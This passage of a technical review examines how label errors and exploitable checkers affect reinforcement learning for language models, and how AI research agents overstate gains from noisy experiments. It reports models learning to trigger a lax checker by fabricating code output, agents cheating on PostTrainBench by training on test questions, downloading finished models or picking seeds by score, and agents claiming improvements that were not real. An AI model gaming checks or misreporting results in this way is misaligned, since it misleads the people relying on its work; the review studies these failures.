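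Unanimous groups may explain the difference. If all eight answers are right, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. Flipping each reward independently with a 10% chance makes the rewards unequal in 57% of such groups, and GRPO then lowers the probability of the right answers that were marked wrong. With whole-group flips, the loss was within 1 point at error rates up to 20% and was 2 points at 30%, although the 95% interval for the difference at 20% ran from −2.9 to +1.8 points.

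Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on decimal addition and subtraction with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and only 0.6% when it was "python". With "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output.

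False positives like these can be very rare at first, because few answers contain the word, but they become common as training rewards its use. A $J$ measured before training can therefore be far too high. False negatives tied to a particular format only delayed learning, since the model could stop using that format.

### Wrong answers in the key

A wrong answer key produces another kind of error. On every pass through the data, correct answers to a mislabelled question earn no reward, and answers that match the wrong label earn one.

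Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as incorrect ones. Of 20 labels picked at random, eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in another notation. Zhu and Kang then cleaned the dataset in four steps:

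1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each question.
2. A program compared the supposedly wrong label with that list.
3. GPT-5 compared the labels that still seemed wrong, to catch differences in notation.
4. The researchers checked 100 of its judgments by hand, added any errors to its instructions and repeated the process with a new sample.

They found no errors in the final 100, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The procedure removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 questions.

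Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower after training on the remaining wrong labels than after training on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. Training on the wrong labels worked no better than rewarding the model only for boxing its answer. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of only 5 points on MATH-500. Some of the supposedly wrong labels in their data were correct, which probably explains part of the difference, but Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate ten times higher and made one update per batch instead of eight.

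A further experiment compared GRPO with five variants on an equal mix of wrong and correct labels. The variants were Dr. GRPO, DAPO, truncated importance sampling, SAPO (which uses a softer form of clipping) and PGFC (which corrects rewards for a known error rate). None consistently beat GRPO trained on the same mix, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels.

This experiment is good evidence against PGFC as a remedy for wrong labels, because Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate. PGFC assumes that errors are random, but a wrong label gives the same answers the wrong reward every time. The experiment is weaker evidence about clipping, which has almost no effect with one update per batch.

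Human labelling errors also lowered scores. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### Why another study found more tolerance

Rahman, Shen and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They replaced a set share of correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer out of 96 samples. With up to 30% wrong labels, test scores mostly stayed close to those from clean training. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, deteriorated once the share reached 50%.

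*Checking the Checkers* reconciles Plesner and colleagues' result with Zhu and Kang's by the type of error, random flips in one and the model's own mistakes in the other. That cannot explain this disagreement, because both studies took wrong labels from the model's own answers. They differ in other ways:

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models (mathematics) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
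| Questions | 12,769 | 2,048 that the model sometimes solved |
| Training length | About 600 updates, 3 passes | 496 updates, about 15 passes |
| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalty | None | 0.001 |

The two studies' results may hardly conflict at 30% wrong labels. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%. If the loss grew at a steady rate between those levels, it would be about 3 points at 30%. Rahman and colleagues could easily have missed a loss of that size, because they judged closeness from training curves whose error bands reflect variation from repeated scoring but not from repeated training.

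Zhu and Kang emphasise the loss relative to clean training, while Rahman and colleagues emphasise that the gain over the untrained model remains. These findings can both be true when most of the gain requires very little data. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 after training on only eight correctly labelled questions, about as much as with 2,048. A set of 2,048 questions with 70% wrong labels still has more than 600 correctly labelled questions.

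The effect of a wrong label also depends on how often the model gives that answer. The labels that Zhu and Kang took from Shao and colleagues were the model's most common answers. Rahman and colleagues included questions that the model usually got right, and on those even the most common wrong answer may be rare. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does. Training reinforces active labels, but an inactive label gives every rollout the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

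Inactive labels waste training questions, which can still lower a model's accuracy substantially. When Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 questions, its average over six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with 10% inactive labels and 36.1% with 50%.

Wrong labels can do more harm when training runs longer at a higher learning rate. Zhu and Kang trained a model on entirely wrong labels, and its performance peaked at about step 200 and then declined. Early in training, correct labels can also improve accuracy on mislabelled questions, because every update changes the same weights. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose at a similar pace on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions at first, then lagged on the mislabelled ones.

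*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a related explanation for the tolerance. Errors specific to individual questions push the weights in different directions and largely cancel within a batch, while habits that help on many questions add up. This could be why Zhu and Kang's model didn't collapse when trained on entirely wrong labels, even though a negative $J$ on every question would predict collapse. The evidence for this explanation comes from short training runs on a single Qwen model.

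Earlier training also affects how much label error a model can tolerate. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning. The resulting model could improve through reinforcement learning with 70% of the labels wrong, while the standard instruct version could not.

### What a rising score says about the reward code

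A rising training reward is very weak evidence that the reward code is right. Zhu and Kang's model earned on average 149% more reward on wrong labels than on correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. Rahman and colleagues found nearly identical reward curves for Llama on mathematics at every error rate. One checker used by Egashira and colleagues accepted answers that were close to the right number. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so the reward was nearly perfect and the model had little left to learn from.

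A rising score on separate questions, marked by a correct checker, is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the training rewards are right. Rad and colleagues' model gained 3.2 points when trained with a checker that rejected 70% of right answers. Without the clean run for comparison, that gain would look like a modest effect from a working pipeline. Even after training on entirely wrong labels, Zhu and Kang's model scored slightly higher than it did at the start when given one attempt per question.

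Measuring the checker directly is more informative. A team can mark a sample of rollouts by hand, without seeing the checker's results, and calculate both of its error rates. For the checker in the worked example, a sample of 200 right and 200 wrong answers would give $J$ to within about 0.07. The team should repeat this with rollouts from later in training, since the model's answers change.

Random samples can miss an error that the model has not yet learned to exploit. If 1% of answers trigger the error, a sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore recommends testing the checker before training, using answers designed to fool it, and comparing its verdicts with a stricter checker's. This can expose simple faults, such as accepting the first number in a response.

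## What records of AI research agents show

AI agents now carry out many research experiments on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. For monitoring training runs, it was 79%.

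An agent that changes a training recipe must judge from the new score whether the change helped. It faces the same noise as a human researcher, but it can try many more changes, and the highest score expected by chance rises with the number of attempts.

### How choosing the best score creates a gain

Suppose an agent tries $m$ changes that have no effect and scores each resulting model once. If the scores have a standard deviation of $e$, selection error makes the best score exceed the true accuracy by $\kappa_m e$ on average, where $\kappa_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses $e = 2$ points.

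| Changes tried | $\kappa_m$ | Average false gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 points |

Real changes differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to this case. If true quality has a standard deviation of $s$ across the candidates and their errors are independent, the winner's average lead over the other candidates' general level is

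$$\text{measured lead} = \kappa_m\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times\text{measured lead}$$

With ten candidates, $s = 1$ and $e = 2$, the measured lead is 3.4 points and the true lead is 0.7. Reducing the noise $e$ to half a point lowers the measured lead to 1.7 but doubles the true lead to 1.4, because the agent picks a better candidate.

Many agents instead test one change at a time and keep it if the score rises. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 2 points and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. The agent will accept the change 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of about 1 point when it does. If the agent tries ten such changes, each with independent noise, it has an 82% chance of accepting at least one.

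### Claimed improvements in agents' logs

In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 119 existing agent runs on 12 tasks from three benchmarks. A language model extracted the agents' statements from the logs, and a program checked that each quotation was exact. The researchers compared the agents' verdicts with logged results where available.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can improve a language model by giving each agent ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise a small base model's score on a chosen test. The full benchmark combines seven tests with four base models, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a system for this kind of work. In the original experiments, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the model developers' instruct versions. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished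 instruct model.

| Benchmark | Agent's task | Runs examined | Claimed improvements that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Train a 4-billion-parameter model for one of six tests | 91 | Not measured |
| Chip-Bench | Improve a hardware design | 20 | 29% |
| nanoGPT speedrun | Beat a speed record for training a language model | 8 | 16% |

The percentages come from 150 Chip-Bench experiments and 310 speedrun experiments with logged results. Shi and colleagues counted a claimed improvement as real if the result beat the best earlier result in that run. This is a strict test, since an agent might correctly report an improvement over its previous attempt without setting a new best. The speedrun figure could also be too high, because a logged win may itself be due to chance.

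On the speedrun, the agents' verdicts were still somewhat informative, since only 1% of the experiments they judged to be no improvement had set a new best. Shi and colleagues attribute the false claims to noise, because rerunning the same configuration changed the loss more than most configuration changes did. On Chip-Bench, the agents' claims of improvement were uninformative. Experiments they called improvements set a new best 29% of the time, compared with 31% for experiments on which they gave no verdict.

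False wins also influenced later work. On the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on an improvement that was not real.

None of these percentages measures reinforcement learning. The speedrun is about training a model quickly, and chip design involves no model training. PostTrainBench is closest to the subject, but its logs do not contain the true result of every experiment. Reinforcement learning also produces small gains amid large variation between runs, so agents probably make similar mistakes there, but we cannot tell from the logs how often.

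The PostTrainBench logs contain examples of agents deliberately choosing a seed by its score. Shi and colleagues searched the logs for this and other rule violations. They found only four violations in the runs of two GPT models, and in three of these the agent had rerun a recipe with other seeds and kept the best result. The runs of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had 24 violations, 22 of which involved writing training data from test questions. Their method flagged 10 of the 11 runs that PostTrainBench's own auditors had judged to be cheating.

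### A search for better versions of GRPO

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system that uses agents to search for new reinforcement learning algorithms, starting from GRPO. In each round, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reads the results so far, proposes a change and writes the code. The system then trains Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 5,000 MATH problems and scores it on six mathematics benchmarks. It uses the scores to help choose which algorithms to develop further.

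The main search compared GRPO with 63 variants. Xia and colleagues report one set of scores for each and no repeat runs with different training seeds. The best variant raised the weighted average from 47.8% to 52.5%, a gain of 4.6 points before rounding.

| Benchmark | Measure | GRPO | Best variant | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 | pass@32 | 26.7% | 43.3% | 3.3 points |
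| AIME'24 | pass@32 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 0.7 |
| AMC | pass@32 | 84.3% | 88.0% | 0.5 |
| MATH-500 | One greedy answer | 72.4% | 73.6% | 0.2 |
| Minerva | One greedy answer | 24.6% | 24.3% | −0.1 |
| OlympiadBench | One greedy answer | 35.4% | 35.3% | 0.0 |

More than 70% of the gain comes from solving five more AIME'25 questions, 13 instead of 8 out of 30. Under pass@32, a question that the model solves in 2% of attempts counts as solved 48% of the time. Eight such questions would give the AIME score a standard deviation of 4.7 points across repeated evaluations of the same model.

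The paper calls these results held-out because the questions were not used for training. But the search used the same weighted average to select algorithms, so the winning variant was never tested on data that had played no part in its selection. It averaged only 0.2 points more than GRPO on the three largest benchmarks, which is little evidence of a broader improvement. The variant may still have made the model's answers more diverse, which can raise pass@32 without raising the accuracy of a single answer.

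The published scores of all 64 algorithms can be used for a rough check for selection error. The median is about 47%, and the middle half lie between about 45.2% and 48.4%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution with that median and standard deviation would average about 52.6%, almost exactly the winner's score.

The winner is therefore not an outlier, but the spread reflects both luck and real differences. The breeding formula would shrink the 4.6-point gain to about 2.8 points if the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and to 1.4 if it were 2 points. Retraining GRPO and the winner with several new seeds would give a far better estimate of the gain.

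A parent algorithm's score was also a poor predictor of how well its descendants would do. Xia and colleagues compared 50 pairs of parents selected in the same round, and in 26 pairs the lower-scoring parent led to the better descendant. They take this as support for keeping some low-scoring algorithms in the search, but noisy scores would produce the same pattern.

The explanation of the gain is doubtful too. One step towards the winner was "analytic-variance scaling", which divides advantages by

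$$\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(r^2)-\mathrm{mean}(r)^2}$$

This is another way of writing the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which GRPO already uses. The two formulas differ only in how they handle values close to zero. The variant that introduced the scaling scored 3.1 points above GRPO, but it also had a stricter format penalty and a weaker incentive to keep entropy high. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the gain came from several changes combined.

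The search provides clearer evidence about failures. Five variants scored 11 to 34 points below GRPO, a gap far larger than scoring noise would explain. A single run can show that such a recipe can fail, but not how often it does.

### Re-running the winner

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built checks for lucky results into an agent's workflow. Their agent tuned small networks that steer a spacecraft by imitating an optimal controller, so the experiments involve neither language model training nor reinforcement learning. The procedure would work for both:

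1. Train the unmodified baseline with ten seeds and calculate the standard deviation of its score.
2. Make the agent write down, before each experiment, what result would count as a failure. Label any single-run difference smaller than the noise as inconclusive.
3. After the search, retrain the leading configurations with ten new seeds each, and report the new averages instead of the scores that won the search.
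4. Accept a configuration only if its new average beats the baseline's by at least two of the standard deviations from step 1.
5. Undo the agent's edits one at a time to find out which ones matter, then retrain the simplified recipe with new seeds.

Retraining with new seeds removes most of the selection error because a configuration's luck in the search does not carry over. In a docking task, the configuration with the best single score, 0.33 (lower is better), averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds. A wider network averaged 0.38 and varied much less, so the team chose it. In a simpler rendezvous task, retraining also changed which configuration ranked first.

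The team undid the edits and found that only two changes to the docking recipe were necessary: more demonstrations and longer training. In the rendezvous task, undoing any one of four edits made no difference, but undoing all four together nearly doubled the error, so the team kept them.

The checks require many training runs. The rendezvous search used 57 experiments, and checking its result took at least 39 more training runs: ten for the baseline, 20 for the two leading configurations and nine to undo the edits.

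The two-standard-deviation margin is also very strict. The difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of only 0.45 standard deviations, so a result must be about 4.5 standard errors above the baseline to pass. Both improvements here passed, at 15 and 5.2 standard deviations. But for a reinforcement learning recipe whose scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, real gains of less than 5 points would usually fail. A team looking for smaller gains could set the margin in standard errors and choose the number of runs with the earlier sample-size formula.

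### Keeping some questions unused

The final comparison needs test questions that the search has not used, because new training seeds do not remove luck in the choice of questions.

Hu and Tang measured how much reusing a small test inflates scores. They had a Qwen model rewrite its own instructions, with no change to its weights. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on the same selection set and kept the best if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 separate questions. The three tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

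With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a loss small enough to be chance.

Similar errors appeared when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from instructions that already worked well, and in GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts.

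| System and task | Selection questions | Gain on selection questions | Gain on separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 16 | +12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 256 | +5.4 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 16 | +14.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 256 | +3.3 | +1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | +38.8 | +19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | +18.8 | +1.2 |

The GEPA rows describe the scores the tool uses internally. GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so the table doesn't cast doubt on their published gains.

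Stricter acceptance rules did not solve the problem. Hu and Tang tested one rule that chose a candidate on half of the selection questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, this rule scored 1.6 points lower than keeping the candidate with the best score (standard error 1.2). A rule that used a pilot study to estimate how often changes help scored 2.1 points lower (standard error 1.1). Requiring statistical significance at the 5% level lowered scores on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two model sizes tested, because even real improvements rarely reach significance on so few questions.

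Once a version with a luckily inflated score is in place, later versions have to beat that score. The simple rule therefore becomes stricter over time and may also reject better versions.

Hu and Tang found it more useful to check the whole search afterwards. They scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 used by a search with 16 selection questions. The check removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points can still hide a small improvement, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

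### Limiting what the search learns from a test

A separate test stops being independent once its results guide the search. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) identify three ways that reusing a test leads to false acceptances. The top score among several candidates is partly due to luck, each additional test adds another chance of error, and later candidates can adapt to the test through earlier results.

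With the REUSE method, the agent learns only whether a candidate system was accepted or rejected, never its score or its result on any question. The agent gets detailed feedback from separate development data. A candidate is accepted only if it beats the current system often enough on the questions where the two differ.

The required evidence grows during the search. To keep the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run below $\alpha$, REUSE gives each comparison in round $t$, after $p$ acceptances and with $K$ candidates per round, an error allowance of

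$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The binomial coefficient and the powers of $K$ count the sequences of decisions that could have led to this point. If two systems differ on a share $d$ of questions, the smallest gain that a test with $n$ questions can reliably detect is about $\sqrt{2d\ln(2/\delta)/n}$. The table assumes eight candidates per round, $d = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$.

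| Test questions | Detectable gain, round 1 | Detectable gain, round 100 after three acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.3 points | None |
| 2,000 | 2.7 points | 6.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |

With 500 questions, the size of MATH-500, the two systems would differ on about 50. By round 100, a candidate would not pass even if it answered all 50 correctly. An agent can lower the requirement from the 6.0 points in the table to 5.3 by choosing one candidate on the development data and testing only that one.

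Sun and colleagues tested the method on a conventional machine learning task, predicting the type of tree cover on a piece of land. A Qwen model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The team ran each rule with 30 seeds and checked every accepted change on 50,000 separate examples. These are the results with 2,000 test examples:

| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final true gain |
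|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Divide the 5% equally among all possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

About 19% of the changes that the simplest rule accepted were false improvements, yet its final system was as good as REUSE's. In this experiment, the main benefit of REUSE, the stricter method, was a more reliable list of the changes that had helped. Such a list is more useful for judging whether a method works than for getting the best final model.

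Dividing the error allowance equally also prevented every false acceptance, even though that rule does not account for adaptation to the test. With 10,000 examples, it gained 6.90 points, nearly as much as REUSE's 7.19. The experiment therefore supports strict error control but does not show that accounting for adaptation was necessary.

For reinforcement learning, the guarantee would apply to each trained model, not to the training recipe, so an accepted improvement may still come from a lucky training seed.

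### Agents and human researchers

None of these studies compares how often agents and people mistake noise for progress on the same task. The 16% and 29% figures also can't be compared directly with the results of re-scoring published models, because people usually publish only their most successful experiments, while the logs include everything an agent tried.

That completeness is an advantage because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a human project usually leaves only a paper describing the path that worked. A reader of such a paper rarely knows whether the researchers tried three variants or 60, and so cannot estimate the selection error. Xia and colleagues published the scores of all their variants, which made the calculation above possible.

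Logs can still omit the reasoning behind an experiment, as Claude Opus 5's records on PostTrainBench did. Shi and colleagues scored agents on how often their experiments answered a question the agent had written down. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.08 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5, but its low score may reflect the missing text rather than poor experiments.

Agents can also repeat an experiment without taking up a person's time, although each training run still needs the same amount of computing. On Chip-Bench, no agent used all the time it had, and the median run stopped after 19% of it, so the agents had time to repeat their best results.

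Testing many ideas seems to help agents find good solutions, even though it increases selection error. On nine of ten tasks, the agent run with the best outcome included more new ideas in its second half than the run with the worst outcome. On Chip-Bench, 36% of experiments were the fourth or later attempt at the same idea, but they produced only 10% of the real gain. An agent may therefore do better to test many ideas with one training run each and repeat training only for the few candidates it intends to report.

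The agent's search also varies between runs. Jain and Linares ran their agent only once on each problem. The ten new seeds therefore show that its final recipe works reliably, but not that the agent would find an equally good recipe again. To claim that one research agent is better than another, a team has to repeat the whole search several times with each agent.
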